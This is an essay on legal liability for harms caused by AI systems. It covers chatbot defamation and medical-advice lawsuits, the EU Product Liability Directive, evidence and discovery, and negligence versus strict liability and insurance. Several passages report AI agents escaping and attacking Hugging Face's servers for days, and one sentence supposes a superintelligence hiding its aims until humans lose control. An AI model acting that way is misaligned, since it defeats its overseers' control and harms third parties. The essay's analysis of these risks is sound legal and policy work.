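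The suits closest to an ordinary model error involve medical advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy claim ChatGPT drew up a schedule for her to come off the medicine that was keeping her alive. In another suit, a pastor claims that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT made him delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). Both cases are pending. Their main difficulty is the one Goldman identified, because the alleged harm came from what the chatbot wrote. The epilepsy suit may avoid this difficulty by accusing ChatGPT of in effect practising medicine without a licence, since the issue would then be whether the company should have offered medical advice at all, rather than whether the advice was right.

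### False statements about people

The leading American ruling on defamation by a chatbot favours the developer. In 2023 a journalist gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT replied that it could not open the link, but then produced a fictitious complaint accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The journalist soon found that the accusation was false and published nothing. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 the judge ruled for the company without a trial.

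She gave several reasons, any of which would have been enough. The journalist had seen the chatbot's warnings, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the accusation as fact. Walters had suffered no loss. As a public figure, he also had to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and he had not proved even negligence. Walters argued that no careful company would release a system that makes up accusations. The judge replied that this would be strict liability, not negligence.

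The reasoning on fault is the most useful to developers, because it covers every hallucination that happens despite reasonable precautions. Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done differently. An independent audit would give a future claimant much of that evidence if it showed that rival models produced false accusations far less often, or that the developer had ignored a known defect.

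A plaintiff would also have a stronger case if people had believed the chatbot's false statement. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 because an AI summary above its search results falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River claims that customers cancelled contracts as a result. A private company usually has to prove only negligence, and someone glancing at search results has less reason for doubt than a journalist using a chatbot that has said it can't open the document. Other disputes have ended in private settlements. In August 2025 Meta settled with Robby Starbuck, an activist whom its chatbot had falsely linked to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and made him an adviser.

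European claimants can have an easier time, particularly if they want a correction more than money. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued a provisional order against xAI after Grok's X account posted the false claim that Campact, a campaign group, received taxpayers' money. The court treated the post as a statement by xAI. Campact did not have to prove that xAI had been careless, because it was seeking an order to stop the statement rather than damages.

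Data protection law also lets people in the EU act when a model gets their personal details wrong. They can demand a correction, complain to a regulator without paying a lawyer, and claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss. The EU's highest court held in 2023 that claimants must show actual damage to be compensated, not just a breach of the rules, though the damage need not be serious. OpenAI is responsible for what ChatGPT tells the public, but a company that supplies an AI scribe to a hospital and only follows the hospital's instructions is liable for less than the hospital is.

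Correcting a false output about a person is technically difficult. In 2024 noyb complained in Austria on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had replied that it could block the information but not correct it. Blocking stops the false statement, but it may also hide true information about the person and can leave the false association in the model's weights.

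### What a company tells its customers

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could book at full price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, so Moffatt took it to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

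In February 2024 the tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which is negligence in giving information on which someone reasonably relies. It ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect customers to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had suggested that it could not be liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal found this remarkable because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal person responsible for its own actions. It awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

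The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the chatbot was probably simpler software than today's models, but the reasoning would apply just as well to a modern chatbot. Under that reasoning, a business that uses a chatbot to speak for it is the natural defendant, because it chose to answer its customers that way and knows its own policies. The airline could try to recover what it paid from its supplier, if their contract allowed it.

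A claimant may still prefer to sue the developer when the deployer had little money or little control over the product. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that a North Carolina couple has sued Google, blaming their 13-year-old daughter's suicide plot on a version of Gemini installed on school-issued laptops.

American states have sued OpenAI under consumer protection law over what it promised about its own models. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were not, and also of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". They filed separately, but they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages. Florida had already sued in June, so nine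 state courts may now consider much the same claims and reach different answers. California's later suit over runaway agents also relies on consumer law.

This route suits false outputs better than the others in one respect, because an attorney general does not have to trace a particular injury to a particular reply. But the promise has to be specific enough to be false. Courts usually dismiss vague boasts as puffery, meaning advertising that no sensible customer would take literally. "Reliable" is a borderline case, but an advertised error rate is clearly specific enough. OpenAI can also point out that it warns users about mistakes.

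### How the defences have fared

Since 1996, Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act has stopped courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a person posts a lie on a social network, the victim can sue that person but usually not the network.

A developer would have trouble using Section 230 to defend its own model's output, because the law does not protect a company that is responsible even "in part" for creating the content. Developers can argue that a model only recombines its training data and the user's prompt, but that poorly describes what happened in *Walters*, where ChatGPT invented a lawsuit that neither the journalist nor any website had mentioned. Neither the *Garcia* nor the *Walters* ruling depended on Section 230, so courts have had little occasion to test the defence on chatbots.

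The Section 230 defence still works where other people supplied the harmful material. In September 2026 a federal judge relied on it to dismiss, for now, a claim that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe despite fraudulent apps (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*). The defence has been less effective against claims about how a company designed its own product. A California judge rejected it in cases about social media and young people's mental health (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). A website that only hosts its users' AI-written posts is therefore much safer from liability than the company whose model wrote them.

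Disclaimers helped OpenAI against Walters because the only reader had seen them and did not believe the accusation. They are much weaker when readers rely on an answer, as Moffatt did, or when the victim is a third party who never saw the warning, like the patient whose record the scribe filled in with the wrong drug. A disclaimer can also hurt a developer, because a company that tells every user its model makes mistakes can't easily claim that it didn't foresee one.

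In *Raine*, OpenAI argued that the user had misused ChatGPT, because its terms forbid minors to use it without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to use it for self-harm. No court has ruled on that argument. In many American states, a maker has to design for foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that teenagers will ignore terms of service. The developer has a stronger defence if a user deliberately defeats a safeguard, and a jury may reduce the damages to reflect the user's share of the blame.

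A developer may also be liable for an output that nobody could have predicted, because courts generally ask whether the company could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact words that caused it. Conway held that Garcia had alleged enough because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. The Florida State University cases will test this further, since a developer can foresee that some user will plan violence but not which one. Since January 2026, California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously, although they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or had another cause.

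### Europe's new product law

The EU has settled through legislation much of what American judges are deciding case by case. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under a 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product.

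Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use and misuse, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. According to the directive's introductory text, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that a scribe's notes may contain errors would protect its maker less than OpenAI's warnings did in Georgia. A company also cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

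If the patient's injury came from a fault in the underlying model, the patient could claim against the scribe company as manufacturer and the developer as the maker of a defective component. Companies that change a model can also become manufacturers. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a company should become one when it substantially modifies a general model. Fine-tuning (further training on the company's own data) can change a model a great deal, while writing a better prompt changes little. They recommend keeping a copy of the original model so that investigators can give it the same input. If the original gets the drug right and the modified version gets it wrong, the modification probably caused the error. They think the original developer should generally not be liable for risks that arise only from a customer's use, unless, for instance, it failed to warn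 of known limits.

The directive covers only some kinds of harm, and only individuals can claim.

| Harm from a defective AI product | Covered? | Other possible claims |
|---|---|---|
| A patient takes the wrong drug and falls ill | Yes | Negligence |
| A chatbot causes a medically recognised mental illness | Yes | Negligence |
| An AI agent deletes someone's family photographs | Yes | Contract |
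| An AI agent deletes a company's accounts | No | Contract |
| Bad tax advice costs someone money | No | Contract, consumer law |
| Biased software rejects a job applicant | No | Discrimination law, data protection |
| A chatbot falsely calls someone a murderer | Not for the damage to reputation | Defamation, data protection |

The directive may not cover a chatbot's bad advice, because its introductory text also states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours. The author had meant minutes, and a reader suffered a painful reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer about a medicine is likewise information. A program that produces dangerous answers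 is probably better seen as malfunctioning software, unlike a newspaper, which only carries what its author wrote. Courts have not yet decided the question.

### The gaps that remain

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made fault easier to prove in AI lawsuits under national negligence law. Governments and the European Parliament could not agree on it, and the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

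Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, criticised both laws while the second was still under negotiation. Her main objection is that the Product Liability Directive omits harms such as discrimination, invasion of privacy, lost income, and false information that slowly erodes public knowledge. Much of the damage AI does is non-physical harm of this kind. The directive compensates for pain and suffering only when they accompany a harm it covers, and only as far as national law allows. People also often don't know that software has harmed them, so they never complain.

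This criticism of the directive's scope still holds, because the text she analysed is essentially the one that became law. Other laws fill some of the gaps. Data protection law allows compensation for distress over false personal data, and discrimination law often does the same for biased decisions. Nobody has an obvious claim for the slow spread of subtle errors, because the harm, which may be real and serious, has no individual victim.

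Wachter also denies that the directive creates true strict liability, because claimants have to prove a defect and a causal link. Most lawyers would still call it strict, since claimants don't have to prove fault, but her concern about the practical burden of proof is fair. Under the old directive, the whole EU had only 209 to 452 product liability cases a year, and awards for a death ranged from €20,000 to €1.5 million. The new directive removes the old limits on compensation and includes rules to help claimants with evidence, but it is too early to know whether more people will sue.

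She argues that money is the wrong remedy for many of these harms, and prefers compulsory redesign, outside audits, recalls and temporary bans. The EU has since moved some way towards this, because the AI Office can now order changes to a general-purpose model or have it withdrawn. But an injured person can only ask the office to use that power.

The withdrawn directive might not have helped much. Wachter pointed out that it covered only harm from fully automated systems, so a company could avoid liability by putting a person nominally in charge. It probably would not have covered an AI scribe whose notes a doctor approves. Its withdrawal leaves negligence claims to 27 sets of national rules, so two patients in different countries could suffer the same injury from the same error in their notes, and only one might receive compensation.

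## Who has to prove what in court?

Suppose a woman is prescribed weekly methotrexate for arthritis. She forgets the instructions and asks the chatbot on her clinic's website, which tells her to take 10 milligrams every day. Daily doses can destroy the bone marrow, and ten days later she is in hospital. The clinic built the chatbot on a general model it accesses through a developer's API, wrote the system prompt and connected the model to its own drug leaflets. The patient can describe her injury in detail, but she doesn't know whether the leaflets, the prompt or the model caused the wrong answer.

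### Who holds the evidence

| What the patient must establish | Useful evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| The output | A screenshot; the log of the conversation | The patient; the clinic, and perhaps the developer for a limited time |
| The fault (for negligence) or defect (for product liability) | The system prompt, the leaflets, tests of the finished chatbot, patients' complaints | The clinic |
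| The same | The model version, test results, other customers' complaints, decisions about known faults | The developer |
| Causation | Her prescription, the tablets she has left, her blood tests | The patient, the pharmacy and the hospital |
| The loss | Medical bills and payslips | The patient |

Her most valuable evidence may be a document she has never heard of, such as an engineer's report that the model confused weekly and daily doses. If a manager released the model despite that report, the developer could hardly call the error unforeseeable. The log could also hurt her case, for instance by showing that she typed the name of a different drug.

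Plaintiffs can have trouble getting even the chatbot conversations. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother after long exchanges with ChatGPT, and her estate alleges that OpenAI declined to hand over his full chat history (Fortune, 2025).

### Why the error may not happen again

An expert who asks the chatbot the same question a month later may get the right answer, because the software picks each word partly at random. The language model gives each possible next word a score, and a setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a word with a lower score. Suppose the right word, "weekly", scores 4 points higher than the wrong word, "daily", and all other words score far lower. At temperature *T*, the chance of "daily" is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(4/*T*)), which is about 1.8% when *T* is 1 and about 0.03% when *T* is 0.5. An expert who asked the question 50 times would have a 60% chance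 of seeing the error at least once when *T* is 1, and less than a 2% chance when *T* is 0.5.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can also affect a model's answers. Hacker and Holweg cite research in which adding redundant words made the answers significantly worse. The patient's earlier messages can affect the reply too, so an expert needs the whole conversation.

The model may also no longer be available. In May 2026 the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT recommended a dangerous mixture of substances on the day he died, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). According to Boing Boing's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT advised drug combos that killed a college student* (2026), OpenAI replied that the conversations took place on an earlier version that was no longer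 available. Withdrawing a faulty model protects other users, but if the developer also deletes it, nobody can test it for a court.

Good records would solve most of these problems. For each answer, the clinic should save the conversation, the system prompt, the leaflet passages the software retrieved, the temperature and the exact model version. The log proves what the chatbot told the patient, even if nobody can make it repeat the mistake. The developer should keep a working copy of every retired model so experts can find out how often it made the error and why.

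They should keep all this for years. The EU AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but an injured person in the EU has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, up to a general limit of ten years. A clinic could therefore lawfully delete the log long before the patient's time to sue ran out.

### How the EU eases the burden of proof

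The EU's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes companies share evidence and lets courts presume some of what a claimant can't prove. As corrected in May 2026, it covers products first supplied or used in the EU from 9 December 2026. It can also cover an older chatbot, because a substantial software update counts as a new product. The clinic would be a manufacturer because it developed the chatbot for its own use. The rest of the example assumes that a court treats the chatbot as a product and its wrong answer as a possible defect.

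The patient must first present evidence that makes her claim plausible, and a screenshot and the hospital's diagnosis should be enough. The court must then order the defendants to disclose the relevant evidence they have, as far as is necessary and proportionate. She could reasonably ask for the log, the system prompt, and any tests or complaints about doses. She would have more trouble getting the model's weights.

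According to the introductory text to Directive 2024/2853, a company may have to compile scattered records into a new document. Judges can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees a document or attends a hearing. The clinic has probably never seen the developer's internal tests and so can't disclose them, which gives the patient good reason to sue both the clinic and the developer.

She still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, unless one of these presumptions helps her.

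| What the court presumes | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | The clinic refuses to hand over the log |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The chatbot lacks logging that the law requires |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | The chatbot contradicted the leaflet it had just retrieved |
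| Causation | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Bone marrow damage followed advice to take the drug daily |
| A defect, causation or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and what she needs to prove is likely | The retired model no longer exists |

The second presumption won't help much with missing logs at first, because the AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest. It is uncertain whether the third would apply. The introductory text gives the example of an exploding glass bottle, and a developer would argue that a chatbot's occasional wrong answer is less clearly a malfunction. The last presumption is probably the most useful to her. She would not have to explain how the model works, only to show that a defect was likely, whereas national courts often demand a high degree of probability.

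If the clinic deleted the log before she complained, it would have no log to disclose, so the first presumption might not apply. She would then have to rely on her screenshot and on the rule about excessive difficulty.

The defendants can rebut every presumption. The clinic might produce pharmacy records that suggest she was taking the drug daily before she asked. The developer might run the saved version thousands of times and show that it almost always gets the dose right when it has the correct leaflet.

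Under the directive, a company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be difficult here, because doctors and pharmacists have long known that people confuse weekly and daily doses of methotrexate. A company can't escape liability by blaming an update it controlled. The patient's compensation stays the same if a pharmacist failed to notice the overdose, but a court may reduce it if the patient ignored a clear "once a week" on the box.

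### Discovery in an American court

Before an American trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. The patient can usually do this once her complaint survives an early challenge, without first producing evidence, so discovery goes further than disclosure under the EU directive. But American law has no general presumption in her favour when the technology is complicated. She must use what she finds to prove that her case is more likely right than wrong.

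Companies must stop deleting relevant records once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. The largest dispute over how this duty applies to chatbots arose in the copyright case that *The New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate" all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, according to the trade publication MediaPost. The order covered conversations that users had expected to disappear. Dataconomy (2025) reported that OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended that September, but that it had to keep those it had already saved.

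Wang then ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) notes that OpenAI stores tens of billions of logs, so the sample was around 0.1% or less. The company offered instead to search for conversations involving the publishers' work. In January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he found she had adequately weighed users' privacy, given the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing confidentiality order.

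In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs and parts of its president's journal (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). She also found that a witness for the company "was not sufficiently or properly prepared" (quoted in the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). In July the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of misrepresenting its ability to search its training data (News Plaintiffs, 2026). Their lawyer also accused the company of destroying evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). These are allegations, and in November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether they could win without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

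The dispute shows how much a court can make a developer disclose, but also how long that takes. The publishers sued in 2023 and can afford years of litigation, but few patients can. A large anonymous sample also wouldn't help the patient find her own conversation. The law firm Anderson Kill points out that the 20 million logs left out deleted chats and chats from ChatGPT's Enterprise version. A clinic is more likely to use a business product than the consumer one.

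Her lawyer should therefore write to both companies immediately and ask them to keep her conversation, the model version and any complaints about weekly drugs. This request is easier to justify than an order to save everyone's chats because it is much narrower. If the clinic then deletes her log through carelessness, a federal judge can order measures to repair the damage to her case. The judge can tell the jury to assume that the log would have hurt the clinic, but only if the clinic meant to keep it from her.

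### An audit can help either side

Suppose that six months before the injury, an independent audit found that the model confused weekly and daily doses in 12 of 2,000 test questions. If the developer never told its customers, the patient has strong evidence of a failure to warn. If the developer sent the clinic a clear warning and the clinic ignored it, the audit is evidence for the developer and against the clinic. An audit that tested weekly drugs and found no errors would help the developer show that it took reasonable care.

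Developers cannot avoid strict liability by showing that they took care, but a good audit could still help them rebut a presumption that the product was defective. The audit's value depends on whether it covered the version the patient used. An audit of the developer's procedures would provide little evidence of how that version handled methotrexate.

A report that lists faults can later become evidence, so companies may avoid investigating them. In the United States, companies may also have their lawyers commission the audit and then claim that it is confidential legal advice. Mandatory audits with fixed contents make both tactics harder. Courts could also treat failure to test for an obvious danger as carelessness, so that a developer would not benefit from being unaware of it.

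### Should compliance protect a developer?

Some developers want a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from some liability if it meets set conditions. California considered two versions for AI and then enacted something much weaker. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the wording of each version.

| Rule | Version of SB 813 | What it means for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Complete defence | March 2025 | She loses if the model or application had a certificate, unless the misconduct was intentional |
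| Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | May 2025 | She has to overcome the presumption, for example with a complaint that the developer ignored |
| One piece of evidence among others | Law enacted in September 2026 | The court weighs the audit with everything else |

The March version of California's Senate Bill 813 would have let the state's attorney general choose private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Supporters hoped that legal protection would persuade developers to accept outside checks they could otherwise refuse. The certifiers would have required "heightened care", a stricter standard than ordinary negligence law sets. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* saw some promise in the idea, but warned lawmakers against deciding too early who should certify that a company was making an honest effort.

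The case against a complete defence is stronger. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) argued that immunity removes a reason to be careful and makes injured people bear losses they did not cause. It also found that the certifiers, which would have audited their own independence, faced weak checks. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, counted itself among the few organisations qualified to be a certifier. The California Chamber of Commerce and a group representing consumers' lawyers opposed the bill. The bill's wording did not limit the defence to developers, so the clinic might have used the model's certificate to defeat a claim about its own faulty leaflet.

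*SB 813 (McNerney)* (California Senate Committee on Appropriations, 2025) summarises the presumption in the May version of the bill. It would probably have changed less than it seems, because a patient who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness. The presumption might have influenced a jury in a close case, but it would not have been a defence to a strict liability claim.

Under the final law, an audit that follows a standard identified by the state is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm. The law doesn't require audits, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. The state has until January 2028 to set its criteria. The audits will examine a company's internal controls rather than measure how often a model gives wrong doses, so a court should give them limited weight in a case like this one.

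This is the most sensible of the three rules while audits remain so limited. A presumption would be easier to defend for a specific, measured duty, such as passing an independent test on dangerous drugs. Under the EU directive, complying with the law does not generally protect a manufacturer from liability. It is a defence only if compliance caused the defect, for instance because a regulation required the clinic to display the wrong dose.

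### When the clinic has changed the model

Suppose the clinic had also fine-tuned the model on its doctors' old messages. Under the directive, a company becomes a manufacturer of a modified product if it makes a substantial modification outside the original manufacturer's control. Where product safety rules set no test for this, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and creates or increases a danger.

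The original developer may still be liable. The directive treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised or consented to it. A developer that sells a fine-tuning service arguably consents to the modifications its customers make, at least those within the service's terms. The clinic could try to show that the defect lay in a part of the product it had not modified, but this defence suits a machine better than a neural network, because fine-tuning a network can affect its answers on unrelated subjects.

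Hacker and Holweg's proposal to keep the original model would help a court work out what caused the error. Because answers vary, an expert would need to compare error rates over many runs. Suppose the original model gives the wrong dose in 1 of 1,000 runs, adding the clinic's prompt and leaflets raises this to 2, and fine-tuning raises it to 40. The fine-tuning is then the most likely cause. If the jump came instead when the expert added the leaflets, the clinic should look for an outdated one. They also recommend that the developer test the original model on general tasks and the customer test the finished product in its intended setting. The clinic's test should have included drugs taken once a week.

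If both companies are liable under the directive, the patient can claim the full amount from either without working out each one's share, and the one that pays can try to recover part of it from the other under national law. This matters most if the clinic has little money.

If the clinic used a free open-source model, she may be able to claim only from the clinic, which would still be liable for the chatbot it built. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A large company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services would have a weaker case for that exemption than a volunteer who publishes one as a hobby.

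## Does liability make developers more careful?

A lawsuit can compensate an injured patient, but a developer's fear of being sued may also prevent the injury. The Trump administration is relying on that effect. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks think existing liability laws would be more effective than new rules.

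### When a precaution is worth its cost

In 1947 an American appeals court considered whether a company had been careless in leaving a barge unattended in New York harbour, where it broke loose and sank. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the loss it would cause (*L*). Under the Hand formula, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the expected harm (*B* < *P* × *L*). Economists usually compare the burden with only the part of the expected harm that the precaution would prevent.

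Suppose an AI scribe company handles ten million notes a year, and wrong drug names injure 20 patients at an average loss of $100,000 each. Highlighting uncertain drug names would cost $300,000 a year and prevent ten of the injuries, saving $1 million, so leaving the feature out is negligent. The formula doesn't require the company to pay a pharmacist $2 to recheck each note, because that would cost $20 million and prevent at most the other ten injuries, saving another $1 million.

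Under negligence, a company that adds the highlighting owes nothing to the ten patients who still get hurt. Under strict liability, it owes them $1 million a year. It would still not hire the pharmacists, because paying the patients is cheaper, so both rules lead to the same precautions. But under strict liability, the company will stop selling the scribe if customers don't value it enough to cover those payments. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), by the economist Steven Shavell, argues that under negligence a company has too little reason to limit how much of a risky activity it carries out, because it only has to be careful.

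### When courts can't judge what is safe

Negligence and strict liability lead to the same precautions only if courts can recognise every precaution worth taking. A judge can understand a precaution like highlighting a drug name, but would find it much harder to judge whether another month of post-training would have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face. If courts would never notice that a precaution was missing, a negligence rule gives the developer no reason to take it. Strict liability does, because the developer pays for the harm whatever the court thinks of its methods. Strict liability therefore suits frontier models better, at least where the developer can pay.

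American courts already apply strict liability to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, which can hurt people even when done carefully. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that training and deploying some advanced models should count as such an activity. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues more simply that strict liability would move the risk from society to the companies seeking the revenue.

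Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, proposes something in between. A victim could put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model did something that closely resembled a deliberate wrong or a crime, or that clearly fell short of the safety people can legitimately expect. That rule would help Hugging Face, which can show that agents broke into its servers but not which of OpenAI's decisions let them out. It might also help the patient with the wrong drug in her record, but she would have to show that the error clearly fell short of what people can expect from a scribe.

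### A developer that cannot pay

Both rules assume that the developer can pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. A precaution costing $400 million a year would halve that chance.

| | Without the precaution | With it | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to society | 1% × $100 billion = $1 billion | 0.5% × $100 billion = $500 million | $500 million |
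| Developer's expected payments under strict liability | 1% × $10 billion = $100 million | 0.5% × $10 billion = $50 million | $50 million |
| Developer's expected payments under negligence, if courts require the precaution | $100 million | Nothing | $100 million |

The precaution leaves society $100 million better off after its cost, but a developer under strict liability loses $350 million by taking it. The developer ignores the $90 billion of harm beyond what it could pay, because bankruptcy limits its losses. A negligence rule gives it a somewhat stronger incentive, because a careful developer escapes liability altogether, but avoiding liability is worth only $100 million to the developer, far less than the precaution costs.

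Under strict liability, the precaution makes financial sense only for a developer with at least $80 billion to lose. Investors value some leading developers at more than that, but much of that value is expected future profit, which a disaster could wipe out. No company could cover harm on the scale that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, and nobody would survive to bring a lawsuit.

### Making the developer insure

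An insurer that had to cover the full $100 billion would charge at least $1 billion a year, or $500 million if the developer took the precaution. The $500 million discount is larger than the precaution's $400 million cost, so the developer would take the precaution. A smaller policy would also work if it covered the $70 billion between the developer's $10 billion in assets and the $80 billion in liability at which the precaution pays for itself.

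There is good evidence that requiring hazardous companies to guarantee they can pay for damage can make them safer. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers post a bond or similar guarantee, which reduced the liability they could escape through bankruptcy. Small producers then did much less environmental damage and produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records.

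However, the companies that guarantee oil wells can estimate the risk from thousands of past wells, while nobody has records of AI catastrophes. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, less than half of 1% of the $70 billion in the example. America's nuclear operators must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, but the shared fund relies on contributions for more than 90 reactors, and only about five companies lead the development of frontier models.

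Some insurers have also been moving to exclude ordinary AI risks. In 2025 AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from some business policies, and standard exclusions for generative AI became available in January 2026. A clinic whose policy contains one would have to pay for its chatbot's mistakes itself. But Armilla, a Canadian company, has begun selling policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that pay when an AI product performs worse than it did at the start, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Such cover depends on good audits, because an insurer can sell it only if somebody has measured the accuracy properly.

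### Large damages after small accidents

A developer may be unable to pay for the harm a catastrophe causes, so Weil's main proposal is to make it pay before one happens. Courts sometimes award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, usually for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would also allow them when a smaller accident reveals a risk of harm too large for anyone to compensate.

In the example, the developer ignores $900 million of expected harm each year. Suppose the same weakness also causes a $10 million accident about once every five years, and the precaution would halve that risk too. Punitive damages of $4.5 billion for each small accident would add an expected cost of $900 million a year (20% × $4.5 billion). The precaution would then save the developer an expected $450 million a year in punitive damages, on top of the original $50 million, so it would be worth taking.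 The developer could afford the damages because $4.5 billion is less than half of its assets.

A court seems unlikely to make that award under current law. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. This award is 450 times the compensation. An award of nine times the compensation would be $90 million, and the precaution would then save only $9 million a year in punitive damages. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

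Even without the legal limit, the method works only if small accidents come from the same weakness as large ones. The attack on Hugging Face seems to be a good example, since it did little damage but showed that agents could escape and keep attacking for days. But a developer might learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. And if a superintelligence hid its aims until people had lost control, there would be no small accident to punish the developer for first.

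### Rules that don't wait for an accident

A regulator could order the developer to take the $400 million precaution. This works no matter how little the developer owns, as long as the regulator knows the precaution exists and can check that it was taken. Liability is most useful where the regulator doesn't know what to order, so it complements regulation. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, wants developers to face consequences for a catastrophe even if an attorney general can't prove that their safety plans were inadequate. Otherwise, it argues, developers will ask what they must do to comply instead of how to make their systems safe.

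Liability can also discourage the research that would show what to require of developers. Ramakrishnan expects it to make developers less willing to investigate and disclose new risks, and doubts that judges or legislators can fix this by changing the liability rules. A duty to test models and report incidents, like a mandatory audit, would solve much of the problem. Even the administration, which prefers lawsuits to new rules, seems to need such a duty. On 9 October its AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences.

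### What happened when liability changed

Economists have studied deterrence mostly in medicine, because American states have changed their malpractice laws at different times. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black examined five states that limited compensation for pain and suffering in the early 2000s. Preventable harm to hospital patients, such as infections and surgical complications, increased in those states relative to other states.

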